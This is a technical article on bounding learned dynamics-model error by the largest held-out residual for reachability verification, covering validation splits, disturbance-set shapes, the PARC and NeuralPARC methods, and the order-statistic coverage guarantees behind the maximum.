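# Using the largest held-out error of a learned dynamics model as a disturbance bound in reachability analysis

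## Learned dynamics models, reachable sets and the held-out residual

Reachability analysis methods compute every state a machine could reach over a period of time from a given set of starting states. Engineers use them to check that a robot will clear an obstacle, or that two aircraft will stay apart, without simulating every possible run. The calculation needs a model of how the machine moves. Engineers have traditionally derived this model from physics, but many now fit it to recorded data, often with a neural network. A fitted model is nearly always slightly wrong, so engineers commonly test it on data held out from the fitting and assume that, at each step, the real machine will depart from the model by at most the largest error they found.

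### States, controllers and reachable sets

The *state* of a system is the list of numbers that describes everything about its present condition that affects its future motion. *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) uses a standard control problem, a car in a valley, whose state is its position and velocity. The *input* is what can be chosen at each step, which for the car is a push to the left, a push to the right or no push. A *controller* is a rule that chooses the input based on the state, and here the rule is a neural network. The controller and the car together form a *closed loop*, in which the state determines the input and the two together determine the next state. If x is the state, u is the input and x⁺ is the state one time step later, the car obeys x⁺ = f(x, u), the controller is u = π(x), and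 the closed loop is x⁺ = f(x, π(x)).

The *reachable set* after t steps is the set of all states the closed loop can be in at that time, starting from anywhere in a given set. In principle, we could compute it by applying one step to every state in the starting set, then repeating this on each resulting set until we reach step t. But the starting set has infinitely many members, and for most nonlinear systems nobody can compute the exact reachable set. Tools therefore compute an *over-approximation*, a set that contains the reachable set and may contain other states. A computation is *sound* if it always produces such a set.

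In *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2021), a system passes if each over-approximated reachable set misses the states to avoid at that time and the last set lies entirely inside the goal. Over-approximation cannot cause a false pass, because if the larger set misses the obstacle, so does the true reachable set inside it. It can cause a false alarm, because the part of the larger set that overlaps the obstacle may contain only states that the system never visits.

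Julian and Kochenderfer divided the car's state space into 341,523 small boxes and worked out which pushes the network could choose anywhere inside each box. Sampling 100 random points in each box missed one of the roughly 344,000 possible choices. An exhaustive tool found them all in less than half the time. Even one omission matters, because a sound proof about every starting state must account for every choice the network could make. With the complete list, they proved that the car reaches the top of the hill from any start, even if the push is off by as much as a quarter of its full strength. They could allow for that error because they had the car's equations and chose the size of the error themselves.

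### The learned model and its residuals

Many machines have no trustworthy equations of motion because friction, air drag and contact between objects are hard to describe mathematically, but their motion is easy to record. Each recorded *transition* consists of a state x, the applied input u and the next state x⁺. A *learned dynamics model* f̂ is a function, usually a neural network, fitted to such transitions so that f̂(x, u) predicts x⁺.

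The fitting makes the average error small but does not limit the largest error. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026) point out in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* that safety verification needs a bound on how far the real system can stray from the model, and that a model fitted this way does not provide one. A safe set computed from an inaccurate model can contain unsafe states, as *Data-Driven Hamiltonian Under Parametric Uncertainty* (2026) notes.

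Better reachability software does not correct errors in the learned model. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, built a tool that encloses 100 steps of motion of six coupled quadrotors (72 state variables) in about a fifth of a second. They state that when a planner uses a learned model, the guarantees hold with respect to the learned dynamics, and they suggest widening the sets by a calibrated bound on the model's error.

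To get such a bound from data one needs a measure of error. The *residual* of a transition is the size of the gap between the observed next state and the model's one-step prediction:

r = ‖x⁺ − f̂(x, u)‖

If the state is a single number, the residual is the absolute difference between prediction and observation. If the state has several components, the residual can be the largest component of the gap, or each component can have its own residual, which gives a box instead of a single width. The *validation set* is n recorded transitions that were not used to fit or select the model. The *maximum residual*, w, is the largest of the n residuals.

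A residual combines all the sources of difference between the model's prediction and the recorded state. These include the model's own error and possibly outside disturbances, such as a gust of wind, that no function of x and u could have predicted. In *Disturbance-adaptive Model Predictive Control for Bounded Average Constraint Violations* (2025), the "total disturbance" is the sum of model mismatch and outside disturbance, and the controller design uses a box built from residuals to contain that sum. Sensor noise also contributes to the residual. *Residual-Conservative Model Predictive Path Integral Control* (2026) compares a measured state with a prediction that starts from another measured state, so noise enters through both measurements. Combining these sources is mostly convenient for a bound, since there is no need to know how much each one contributed.

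### From a bound on the error to a bound on the state

The next move is to put the error into the model as an unknown term. A *disturbance* d is a quantity added to the prediction at every step, about which the analysis assumes only that it stays within a stated set W:

x⁺ = f̂(x, u) + d, with d in W

If the state is a single number and the maximum residual is w, the set W is the interval from −w to w. The analysis allows d to take any values in W, whether random, constant, or the worst possible every time.

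Computing with this model takes one extra operation, the *Minkowski sum*. The Minkowski sum of two sets A and B, written A ⊕ B, is the set of all sums of an element of A and an element of B. For two intervals, this means adding the lower ends and adding the upper ends. If P is the set of predictions and W the set of permitted errors, then P ⊕ W contains every prediction and every state that differs from one by a permitted error. The construction is widespread. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) also adds a set of errors to a set of predictions, but its errors accumulate over several steps before they are measured.

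The method rests on a deterministic implication with no probability in it. Suppose that the following two things are true:

- for every state and input in the stated domain, the true next state differs from the model's prediction by at most w;
- the computation that pushes a set through the model is sound.

If the gap between the model's prediction and the true next state is at most w everywhere in the domain, the inflated sets contain every true trajectory for as long as the sets stay inside the domain. The proof is by induction. The starting set contains the starting state by construction. If the current set S contains the true state x, then the set P computed from S contains the prediction f̂(x, π(x)), because the computation is sound. The gap between that prediction and the true next state lies in W, since its size is at most w, so the true next state lies in P ⊕ W, which is the current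 set for the following step.

A number w that satisfies the first condition is a *sound bound*, so no error exceeds it for any state and input in the domain. Researchers who can obtain a sound bound apply the implication directly. *Neural Abstractions* (Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe, 2023) replaces a known but awkward system of equations with a neural network, certifies a bound on the difference, and treats that bound as a disturbance. Any proof that the disturbed network is safe then also proves that the original system is safe. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) states the same containment for discrete-time systems, meaning that every trajectory of the true system is also a trajectory of the disturbed network.

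### One step of an example

Take a system whose state is a single number and whose learned closed-loop model is

x⁺ = 0.9x

The factor 0.9 already includes the controller's effect, so there is no separate input term. The system starts in the interval [0.9, 1.1]. The largest residual over the n = 1,000 validation transitions is 0.02, so w = 0.02.

The model sends 0.9 to 0.81 and 1.1 to 0.99, and everything between lands between, so the set of predictions after one step is [0.81, 0.99]. This is exact, since multiplying an interval by a constant loses nothing. Adding [−0.02, 0.02] gives

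[0.81, 0.99] ⊕ [−0.02, 0.02] = [0.79, 1.01]

The inflation matters if, for example, the state must never exceed 1.0 once the system is running. The system would pass using the learned model alone, whose reachable set goes up to 0.99, but the inflated set goes up to 1.01. The real system may never exceed 1.0, but the analysis no longer shows that.

The set computation in the example is sound, but the implication also requires that no error at any state in the domain be larger than 0.02. The data establish this only for the 1,000 recorded errors. If the real system occasionally lands 0.03 above the prediction when it starts near 1.1, a start at 1.1 can lead to 1.02, which is outside [0.79, 1.01]. Such errors could occur without appearing in the 1,000 recordings.

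### "Always" and "in n observations"

The method takes a valid implication and replaces its premise, "the error is always at most w", with "the error was at most w in n observations". Researchers who match models to measured systems define these two cases separately. Lützow and colleagues call a model *reachset-conformant* if its reachable sets enclose those of the real system at every time step and for every test case (a starting state and a sequence of inputs) under which the system can operate. A weaker, data-driven version requires only that the model's sets contain the outputs measured in a finite collection of test cases. Lützow and colleagues state explicitly that finite data cannot certify the stronger relation. The same limitation appears in *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024), which notes that a finite number of samples can be used to check conformance for those samples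 but not to prove it in general.

The weaker premise is still useful, because the share of future errors that the maximum covers depends on n and can be estimated under conditions that the user has to check. The estimate stays below 100 per cent because an unrecorded error can be larger than every recorded one.

Mathiesen and colleagues show how to verify that an error bound holds over the whole domain. The user can pick a candidate bound from the largest error seen in training, much as the held-out method does. The method then searches the domain for a state where the error is larger, splitting the domain into smaller and smaller boxes until it has cleared every box or found a genuine counterexample. The search needs functions that provably enclose the true dynamics on each box, and the largest systems they handle have seven dimensions.

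That requirement largely explains why people still use the maximum residual. An engineer who has only recordings of a machine cannot supply enclosing functions. Other methods that work directly from data may require a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. An earlier form of the data-driven Hamiltonian, which bounds the safe set from trajectories without a model, needed one for the dynamics, and its safe sets were far too cautious when the constant was large or the data were sparse. The maximum residual requires neither enclosing functions nor a Lipschitz constant. Computing it takes one model prediction per recorded transition and a search for the largest error.

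The held-out error bound also works with existing software, because reachability tools have long accepted a bounded disturbance. *Safety Verification of Model Based Reinforcement Learning Controllers* (Gupta and Hwang, 2020) is an early example of the general approach with neural networks. Gupta and Hwang split their data into training and validation sets, fitted a network to the training set, and used its validation errors to build a box of possible model errors, symmetric about zero in each dimension. They then gave the box to an existing MATLAB toolbox as an adversary that always pushes the system in the worst direction. They assume the box is large enough and leave estimating it to earlier techniques.

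Gupta and Hwang tried this on a simulated ground robot and a simulated drone, and in both cases the reachable states ran into an obstacle, so the controller failed the check. An error box that is too small matters little for that result, since enlarging the box only adds reachable states. It matters more for the other output of their analysis, the set of starting positions from which the controller is safe, because a larger error could make some of those positions unsafe. In simulation, they could compare that set with sampled trajectories of the true system. For a machine known only through its recordings, the comparison would have to use the recorded trajectories, which are again a finite sample.

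## Collecting residuals and taking their maximum

An engineer who wants a disturbance bound from recorded data works through six steps:

1. Fix the domain, the set of states and inputs for which the bound is meant to hold.
2. Choose how to sample transitions from that domain.
3. Set aside n transitions as the validation set before fitting the model.
4. Run the fitted model once on each validation transition and record the gap between its prediction and the observed next state.
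5. Choose the shape of the disturbance set W.
6. Take the maximum, which fixes the size of W.

The result is a number such as 0.02. A reader can't tell from it which choices led to it, so anyone judging the bound needs to know what the engineer did at each step.

### The domain and the sample

The domain has to contain every state in the inflated reachable sets, because the method is justified only while the sets stay inside it. Engineers can't know those sets before knowing w, so they usually guess a domain, compute the sets, and collect more data if the sets extend outside it. For the example system x⁺ = 0.9x, the lower end of the inflated set falls below 0 at the 17th step, leaving a domain of 0 to 1.2.

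A wide domain avoids this problem and lets one bound serve many manoeuvres, but the region where the model is worst then sets w everywhere. Engineers can reduce this effect by dividing the domain into cells and taking a separate maximum in each, though each maximum then rests on fewer residuals. For example, 1,000 transitions spread evenly over 27 cells leave about 37 per cell.

The domain should also stay within the data used to fit the model. Chung, Jung and colleagues (2024) describe PARC, a method for steering robots through narrow gaps, in *Goal-Reaching Trajectory Design Near Danger with Piecewise Affine Reach-avoid Computation*. In one demonstration, they fitted a model to simulated runs of a drifting car. They state that the results are valid only for starting conditions inside the fitting data, and that the error samples should come from there too. PARC also trims its computed set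 of safe starts to the region where the errors were sampled.

Uniform random sampling treats all parts of the domain alike, but it requires starting the system in any state, which is easy in a simulator and often impossible on a machine. Recording the machine under its own controller is easier, and the recordings resemble later operation as long as the controller and conditions stay the same, but they contain few examples of unusual behaviour. Deliberately searching for states with large errors is a good way to refute a bound, since a single error above w shows that w is not sound. However, the search results are not a random sample of future transitions, so the engineer should keep them separate from the validation set, whose coverage figure depends on random sampling.

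The choice of inputs can matter as much as the choice of states. Chung and colleagues compared PARC with FaSTrack, an earlier method that uses known equations to compute the worst tracking error a robot could make if its planner acted as an adversary. For a simulated quadrotor, FaSTrack's error box measured 2.47 by 2.47 by 0.1 metres, wider than the 1.8-metre gap the quadrotor had to fly through, and FaSTrack found no route to the goal from any of 8,100 starting positions. PARC sampled errors only from flights that followed the kind of plan it would issue, and these errors were much smaller. It found a route from 2,592 of the positions, and none of those flights crashed. However, PARC's smaller box applies only to that kind of plan, and it is based on the largest sampled error rather than a computed worst case.

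### Why the validation set must be separate

Residuals on the training data are too small because the model was fitted to make them small. In the extreme case, a network with enough parameters can memorise its training transitions. The largest training residual is then zero, however badly the network predicts other transitions.

Textbook regression theory gives the size of the effect in a simpler case. Suppose that a linear model with p coefficients is correct, and that an engineer fits it by least squares to N observations with noise variance σ². The expected mean squared residual is then

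- σ²(1 − p/N) on the training data;
- σ²(1 + p/N) on fresh observations at the same inputs.

With 50 coefficients and 200 observations, the mean squared training residual is 0.75σ² and the mean squared error on fresh data is 1.25σ², so fresh errors are typically about 1.3 times as large as the training residuals.

Choosing between models has a similar effect. If an engineer trains ten networks and keeps the one with the smallest errors on some dataset, those errors are small partly by luck. The data therefore need to be split into three parts, one to fit the models, one to choose between them and one kept untouched until the end. The maximum has to come from the untouched part, which machine-learning practitioners usually call the "test set", and not from the part used for choosing, which they call the "validation set".

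Holding out more data leaves less for training, which usually gives a worse model and larger errors, but a larger validation set supports a claim about a larger share of future errors. A larger validation set also tends to give a larger w, since adding a residual to a sample can raise the maximum but never lower it. An engineer can therefore get a smaller bound by checking fewer transitions, so w means little unless n is reported with it.

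### What a residual contains

The engineer should store each residual as a signed vector (the recorded next state minus the prediction), because its size alone does not show whether the model errs mostly in one direction. If the network predicts the change in state, as Gupta and Hwang's does, the error is the same because the recorded starting state cancels out. The time step must match the one in the reachability analysis, since errors collected over 0.1 seconds do not bound the errors over 0.05 seconds.

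The sources of error separate neatly in an equation. Let the machine follow x⁺ = f(x, u) + v, where v is the outside disturbance, or *process noise*. The sensors report y = x + η and, one step later, y⁺ = x⁺ + η⁺, where η and η⁺ are *measurement noise*. The error vector is then

e = y⁺ − f̂(y, u) = [f(x, u) − f̂(x, u)] + v + η⁺ + [f̂(x, u) − f̂(y, u)]

The first bracket is the model's own error. The last bracket appears because the model started from a slightly wrong state. A better model shrinks the first bracket but cannot remove v or η⁺.

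Process noise belongs in the disturbance set because it moves the machine. Measurement noise does not belong there, but it can make up much of the bound. In the system x⁺ = 0.9x, sensor errors of at most 0.005 can add up to 0.005 + 0.9 × 0.005 = 0.0095 in a residual, nearly half of a bound w of 0.02.

Subtracting the 0.0095 that noise can contribute from w would be a mistake, because noise can make a model error look smaller as well as larger. If a recorded residual is 0.02, the true gap could be anywhere from 0.0105 to 0.0295. If the bound has to cover the true gaps even for the recorded transitions, the engineer must add 0.0095 to w. Better sensors during data collection, such as external motion capture, are a safer way to get a smaller bound.

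The procedure so far restarts the model from a recorded state at every step. The alternative is to start the model once, let it run on its own predictions, and compare the resulting trajectory with the recorded one. A trajectory error already includes the build-up of many one-step errors, so it applies only at the time of the comparison. Adding it at every step would count the same errors repeatedly. Using a one-step error to bound a whole trajectory would omit the build-up.

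### The shape of the disturbance set

When the state has several components, the same residuals can give very different disturbance sets. Suppose a model predicts position in metres and velocity in metres per second, and five validation transitions produce these errors:

(0.020, 0.10), (−0.010, −0.06), (0.015, 0.08), (−0.020, −0.09), (0.005, 0.02)

The simplest bound takes the largest component of any error, which is 0.10, and applies it to both coordinates. This allows position errors five times as large as any in the data, because the maximum is taken over values in both metres and metres per second. A *scaled norm* avoids this by dividing each component by its typical size before taking the maximum. These sizes can come from the training residuals. With scales of 0.01 for position and 0.04 for velocity, the largest scaled error is 2.5, and the set becomes a rectangle of ±0.025 by ±0.10.

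Taking a separate maximum for each coordinate gives ±0.020 by ±0.10, the smallest rectangle centred on zero that contains the data. This needs no scales, but the bounds for all coordinates must hold at once, which weakens the coverage claim for a given n. If the errors are mostly on one side of zero, the engineer can set each interval from the smallest error to the largest. For errors between −0.005 and 0.02, this gives an interval 0.025 wide instead of the symmetric interval's 0.04.

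The two errors in the example rise and fall together. A rectangle with sides along the axes cannot capture this, but a *zonotope* can. A zonotope is the set of points c + b₁g₁ + … + bₘgₘ, where c is a centre, the vectors g₁ to gₘ are called *generators*, and each coefficient b lies between −1 and 1. With two generators in the plane, it is a parallelogram. The parallelogram centred on zero with generators (0.02, 0.10) and (0, 0.01) contains all five errors and has a tenth of the rectangle's area.

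| Shape | Fixed beforehand | Taken from the validation set | Area in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square, one unscaled norm | nothing | one maximum | 0.0400 |
| Rectangle, one scaled norm | the scales | one maximum | 0.0100 |
| Rectangle, one maximum per coordinate | nothing | two maxima | 0.0080 |
| Smallest parallelogram along given directions | the directions | the centre and two lengths | 0.0008 |

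Finding the smallest zonotope is a linear program once the directions of the generators are fixed. The unknowns are the centre c, a length αⱼ ≥ 0 for each generator, and coefficients βᵢⱼ for each error eᵢ. The constraints are

eᵢ = c + Σⱼ βᵢⱼ gⱼ and |βᵢⱼ| ≤ αⱼ

and the quantity to minimise is the sum of the side lengths of the box around the zonotope, which is linear in the αⱼ. Zonotopes also suit reachability software. To apply a linear map to one, the software only has to map the centre and the generators, and to add two zonotopes it adds the centres and merges the lists of generators.

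An ellipsoid can fit correlated errors without anyone having to choose directions. Standard convex optimisation solvers can find the smallest-volume ellipsoid around a set of points. Ellipsoids are less convenient in the reachability computation, because the Minkowski sum of two ellipsoids is generally not an ellipsoid. The software has to enclose the sum in a new ellipsoid at each step, which adds some slack.

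Reachset-conformant identification extends this optimisation by looking for the smallest uncertainty sets with which the model conforms to the recorded test cases. If each test case is a single step from a known state, this amounts to finding the smallest zonotope W that contains every one-step error.

With longer test cases the two requirements differ, and the conformant set can be the smaller one. Suppose the system x⁺ = 0.9x follows its model exactly for nine steps and then lands 0.03 away from the prediction on the tenth. By then, a disturbance bound of w has widened the reachable set by about 6.5w on each side, so a w of about 0.0046 is enough to contain the measurement, whereas a one-step bound would have to be 0.03. The value 0.0046 is too small for an engineer who restarts the analysis from a newly measured state at every step, because the set one step ahead would miss the deviation.

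An engineer can fit the shape of the disturbance set first and then scale it using a single maximum. Let W₀ be a set fitted to the training errors, such as a zonotope along their main directions. Define the residual r of an error e as the smallest λ ≥ 0 such that e lies in λW₀. If w is the largest of the n validation residuals, the disturbance set is wW₀. The scaled norm is the special case in which W₀ is a rectangle. The training errors determine only the proportions of the set, so it does no harm that they are a poor guide to the size of future errors.

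### Taking the maximum

The last step is to find the largest residual, and the main risk is interfering with the result. The largest residual often looks like an outlier that an engineer may want to delete. Deletion is legitimate if a sensor dropped out or the logger wrote a corrupted line, provided that the same rule applies to every transition and does not depend on the size of the residual. A transition that merely looks odd should stay, because the maximum is meant to capture rare large errors. If the engineer refits the model after looking at that transition, the validation set is also no longer truly held out for the next maximum.

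Gupta and Hwang set their error box at plus and minus three standard deviations of the validation errors in each coordinate, instead of using the maximum error. For a ground robot, they trained models on 300, 600 and 1,000 samples. The standard deviation for the x coordinate fell from 0.00114 with the smallest training set to 0.00031 with the largest, so the half-width of the box fell from about 0.0034 to 0.0009.

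The three-standard-deviation box hardly depends on the size of the validation set, and a single outlier barely changes it. But it may be smaller than errors the engineer has already seen. If the errors follow a normal distribution, 0.27 per cent of them lie more than three standard deviations from the mean, so with 257 or more validation errors, at least one is more likely than not to lie outside that range. For other distributions, up to one in nine can lie outside. The box also misses a constant bias, because it is centred on zero and the standard deviation measures spread around the mean.

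The size of the box may have affected Gupta and Hwang's results. Of their three models, the one trained on the least data had the widest box, and its computed safe starting positions agreed best with the true system. The other two showed small errors, which Gupta and Hwang link to how conservative the error bound was. Each model had its own controllers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the box.

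### Published practice: PARC and NeuralPARC

PARC applies the maximum to *tracking error*, the difference between a planned trajectory and the one the robot follows. Chung and colleagues sample starting states and plans uniformly, simulate each one, and record the largest error in each coordinate over each short time interval. They combine all sources of error, including disturbances and state estimation, into this one measure. The largest errors in each interval define a box. They enlarge the obstacles by this box and shrink the goal by the box at the final time, which serves the same purpose as inflating the reachable set.

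Their proof needs the sampled maximum to be at least as large as the true maximum over the whole region. They state this as a formal assumption, valid for "a large enough" number of samples, and call it "clearly a potential weakness of the method". They argue that it holds in practice because the sampling produces adversarial pairs of starting state and plan, but uniform sampling finds such pairs only by chance. If the worst errors occur only where each of six variables is in the extreme tenth of its range, they occupy a millionth of the region, and 10,000 uniform samples have about a 1 per cent chance of landing there. PARC's separate maxima for smaller cells keep a large error in one cell from widening the bound elsewhere, but each cell still needs its own samples.

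Chung and colleagues also used a maximum to carry PARC from simulation to a real robot. The *sim-to-real gap* is the difference between what a simulator predicts and what the machine does, and an engineer can measure it like any other residual, with the simulator in the place of the learned model. In each coordinate,

|real − planned| ≤ |real − simulated| + |simulated − planned|

so a bound on the gap can simply be added to a bound on the simulated tracking error. The team collected tracking errors in simulation for a small wheeled robot, found by experiment that the simulated and real positions differed by less than 0.005 metres, and added 0.005 metres to the simulated maximum in both directions. The robot, 0.21 metres across, then passed through a 0.32-metre gap and reached its goal from all 17 starting configurations. They note that the test was an easy one, because the robot moved at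 no more than 0.1 metres per second and knew exactly where the obstacles were.

NeuralPARC, the successor to PARC, applies the same procedure to a learned model. In *Guaranteed Reach-Avoid for Black-Box Systems through Narrow Gaps via Neural Network Reachability*, Chung, Jung and colleagues (2024) train a network that predicts a whole trajectory at once from the settings of a manoeuvre, such as the speed at which to begin a drift. The errors are therefore trajectory errors, unlike the one-step residuals defined above. To bound them, the method samples starting positions, settings and disturbances uniformly, runs the real system or its simulator, and takes the largest error in each coordinate for each interval between time steps and for the final state. Chung, Jung and colleagues write, "We assume this approach provides an upper bound to the modeling error." Their guarantee depends on that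 assumption.

The number of maxima grows quickly. One of the experiments steers a simulated boat for 10 seconds in steps of 0.1 seconds and has separate error bounds for 27 cells of the settings. Each cell has one maximum per coordinate for each of the 100 intervals and one per coordinate for the final error. With two coordinates, that makes 202 maxima per cell and 5,454 in all. The guarantee for a plan relies on all 202 maxima in its cell.

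Chung and colleagues report three tests of NeuralPARC, and in all of them the vehicle reached the goal and avoided the obstacles:

- **Simulated drift parking.** They trained networks on 10,000 trajectories and ran the search for a safe plan 100 times from different random starting points. There was no outside disturbance. PARC, given the same task, found no safe plan because its error bound was too large.
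- **Drift parking with a model car.** They sampled 60 settings, trained a network on the resulting runs, found one safe plan and had the car repeat it 10 times.
- **A simulated boat under a learned controller.** They trained on 5,000 trajectories, with disturbances to the boat's mass, forces, position, velocity and controls among others, and again ran the search 100 times.

These tests count collisions and missed goals, not how often an error exceeded its bound. An error can exceed the bound without causing a collision if the plan leaves some room. The ten runs of the model car also test only one plan.

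A more accurate model sped up planning in the simulated parking test. Widening the network's hidden layers from six units to eight reduced the error, and the average time to find a first safe plan fell from 3.14 to 1.90 seconds, even though the larger network was more complex to analyse. Chung, Jung and colleagues (2024) say in *Neural Piecewise Affine Reach-avoid Computation (NeuralPARC)*, the description that accompanies the code, that adding neurons can make the modelling error arbitrarily small.

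That can be true for the simulated car, which had no random disturbance, but not for the boat or the model car. The network's only input is the settings of the manoeuvre, so if two runs with identical settings end a distance D apart, its prediction is off by at least D/2 for at least one of them. Chung and colleagues report that the model car's motion varied significantly between runs with the same settings.

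Neither the NeuralPARC paper nor the description of its code gives the number of error samples. The paper describes error sampling as a separate stage after training but does not say whether the samples were separate from the training data. This matters most for the model car, for which the paper mentions only the 60 sampled settings. If the same 60 runs were used both to train the network and to compute the error bound, the bound would be too small. Each output of that network is a weighted sum of eight features plus a constant, so even if the features are treated as fixed, each output has nine coefficients fitted to 60 runs. By the regression formula above, the mean squared error on new runs would be about 1.35 times that on the training runs. The true ratio would probably be higher because the network also learns the features.

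Chung and colleagues say that one of NeuralPARC's two key limitations is its dependence on the number of error samples, which restricts the method to systems where data are easy to collect. If a larger error appears in operation, they suggest raising the bound or retraining the network on the new data. Either change protects later plans, but not the one during which the error appeared.

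## The share of future errors the maximum covers

A validation set of n transitions gives one maximum residual, w, and the next residual may be larger. The *exceedance probability*, ε, is the probability that a new residual is larger than w, and the *coverage* is 1 − ε. Nobody can read either number off the recordings, because both depend on the unknown distribution of the residuals. But n alone determines how likely the exceedance probability is to lie below any given level, under three conditions:

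- the engineer fixed the model and the definition of the residual before using the validation set;
- the n validation residuals and the new residual are independent draws from one probability distribution;
- that distribution is continuous, so two residuals never tie.

### From n residuals to a coverage figure

For a level such as ε = 0.003, let q be the size that a new residual exceeds with probability exactly ε. The engineer does not know q and does not need to know it.

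1. The exceedance probability of w is above ε exactly when w is smaller than q.
2. Since w is the largest residual, it is smaller than q exactly when all n residuals are.
3. Each residual is smaller than q with probability 1 − ε, and the residuals are independent, so all n are smaller with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ.

Therefore

P(exceedance probability of w > ε) = (1 − ε)ⁿ

For n = 1,000 and ε = 0.003, this is 0.0496. An engineer who claims that at most 0.3 per cent of new residuals exceed w has a chance of just under 5 per cent of having drawn a validation set for which the claim is false. If β is that chance, the *confidence* is 1 − β. Setting (1 − ε)ⁿ equal to β and solving gives the two formulas that engineers use in practice:

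ε = 1 − β^(1/n) and n = ln β / ln(1 − ε), rounded up

By the same reasoning, the coverage is below c with probability cⁿ, so it follows a Beta(n, 1) distribution. When n is large, nearly all of this distribution's weight is close to 1.

The same distribution applies to every machine and every model because the argument uses only the ranks of the residuals (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*). Replacing each residual by its percentile in the unknown distribution does not change the ranks, and percentiles are uniform between 0 and 1. The largest of n independent uniform numbers follows Beta(n, 1). If the residuals can tie, for instance because a sensor rounds its readings, the Beta distribution gives a lower limit on the coverage, so the claim is conservative.

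The quality of the model therefore does not affect the coverage figure. If an engineer replaces a good network with a poor one, w rises and the reachable sets grow, but 1,000 validation transitions still give the same 0.3 per cent bound on the share of future errors that exceed w.

### Average coverage and coverage with confidence

The mean of Beta(n, 1) is n/(n + 1), so the average exceedance probability is 1/(n + 1). The same result follows without integration. The new residual and the n old ones are all draws from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the largest, and the new one is the largest with probability 1/(n + 1). With n = 1,000, that is 1/1,001, or about 0.1 per cent.

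This is an average over all the validation sets the engineer could have drawn, and the engineer has only one. About 37 per cent of validation sets of this size give a w whose exceedance probability is above the 0.1 per cent average, and about 5 per cent give one above 0.3 per cent. So the running example, with n = 1,000 and w = 0.02, supports two different statements:

- averaged over validation sets, a new residual exceeds the maximum 0.1 per cent of the time;
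- with 95 per cent confidence, new residuals exceed 0.02 at most 0.3 per cent of the time.

The statistician Proschan, comparing intervals for normally distributed data, distinguished those that contain a proportion P of the population on average from those that contain at least P in a stated share of repeated samples. Mistaking the first kind for the second can make a bound seem more reliable than it is. In *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees*, a threshold chosen from 100 scores to give 95 per cent coverage on average gives less than 95 per cent for 43.6 per cent of the datasets.

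The average coverage is the right figure for a manufacturer who repeats the whole procedure on thousands of machines, each with its own validation set, and cares about the total number of exceedances across the fleet. An engineer who computes one w to certify one machine needs a lower bound on coverage that holds with a stated confidence.

### How many transitions a claim needs

The table gives the smallest n for which the maximum residual reaches each coverage.

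| Coverage | On average | With 95% confidence | With 99% confidence | With β = 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19 | 59 | 90 | 405 |
| 99% | 99 | 299 | 459 | 2,062 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 20,713 |
| 99.99% | 9,999 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 207,223 |

Moving down a column, each tenfold reduction in the exceedance probability takes about ten times as much data. Raising the confidence takes much less additional data, because n depends on β only through its logarithm. Reducing the chance of a false claim from 5 per cent to one in a billion multiplies n by about seven. At 95 per cent confidence, ln β is very close to −3, so the exceedance probability is at most about 3/n.

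A small sample supports only a weak guarantee. Chung and colleagues, for example, sampled 60 settings for NeuralPARC's model car. If those 60 runs were a separate validation set and each produced a single scalar error, the largest error would cover at least 95.1 per cent of future runs with 95 per cent confidence, so about one run in 20 could exceed it. Average coverage would be higher, at 98.4 per cent. This is only an illustration, because NeuralPARC takes many maxima from its runs.

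### One formula in four literatures

Someone judging a published bound may meet this result under any of four names, often with different symbols.

A tolerance limit is a number computed from a sample so that, with a stated confidence, at least a stated share of the population lies on one side of it. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) traces the simplest kind, which uses order statistics as the limits, to a 1941 paper by Samuel Wilks. The n sorted values divide the number line into n + 1 blocks, each containing 1/(n + 1) of the population on average. An interval that leaves out m blocks misses a share of the population that follows Beta(m, n + 1 − m). The maximum, used as an upper limit, leaves out only the top block, so m = 1.

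The same reasoning applies to the signed interval from the smallest error to the largest, which suits a model that errs mostly on one side. This interval leaves out two blocks, one below the smallest error and one above the largest, so m = 2. Claiming 95 per cent coverage with 95 per cent confidence then takes 93 transitions instead of the 59 needed for the maximum alone.

Conformal prediction turns any fitted model into one that outputs sets. It gives each of n held-out examples a score for how badly the model predicted it, such as a residual, and uses one of the sorted scores as a threshold. For coverage of at least 1 − α on average, the threshold is the score of rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the smallest. The maximum, which has rank n, corresponds to α = 1/(n + 1). For a smaller α, the required rank exceeds n, so the threshold has to be infinite.

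Vovk also proved the statement with confidence attached, for any rank. At the top rank it reduces to the condition (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ β, which is both necessary and sufficient for continuous scores. Vovk uses "confidence level" for the target coverage 1 − ε, not for 1 − β, which can mislead a newcomer. He also gives a simpler but looser guarantee based on Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far an observed frequency is likely to stray from its probability. For the maximum of 1,000 residuals, the looser guarantee bounds the exceedance probability at 4.0 per cent and the exact one at 0.3 per cent, so a published guarantee may be surprisingly weak because of the formula used.

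**Scenario optimisation.** Here an engineer has a constraint that depends on something random, replaces it with the constraints from n random samples, and solves the resulting ordinary optimisation problem. For the maximum residual, the problem has one unknown:

minimise w subject to rᵢ ≤ w for i = 1, …, n

Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs* (2008), proved that for a convex problem with d unknowns, the solution violates a new constraint with probability above ε in at most a fraction

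Σ C(n, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to d − 1

of the draws, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. With d = 1 only the term (1 − ε)ⁿ remains. The proof rests on *support constraints*, those whose removal changes the solution. A convex problem with d unknowns has at most d of them, and the formula is exact when it always has d. The maximum always has exactly one, the largest residual, so for w the formula is exact. An earlier bound for the same problem would have demanded 159 samples, not 59, for the 95 per cent claim.

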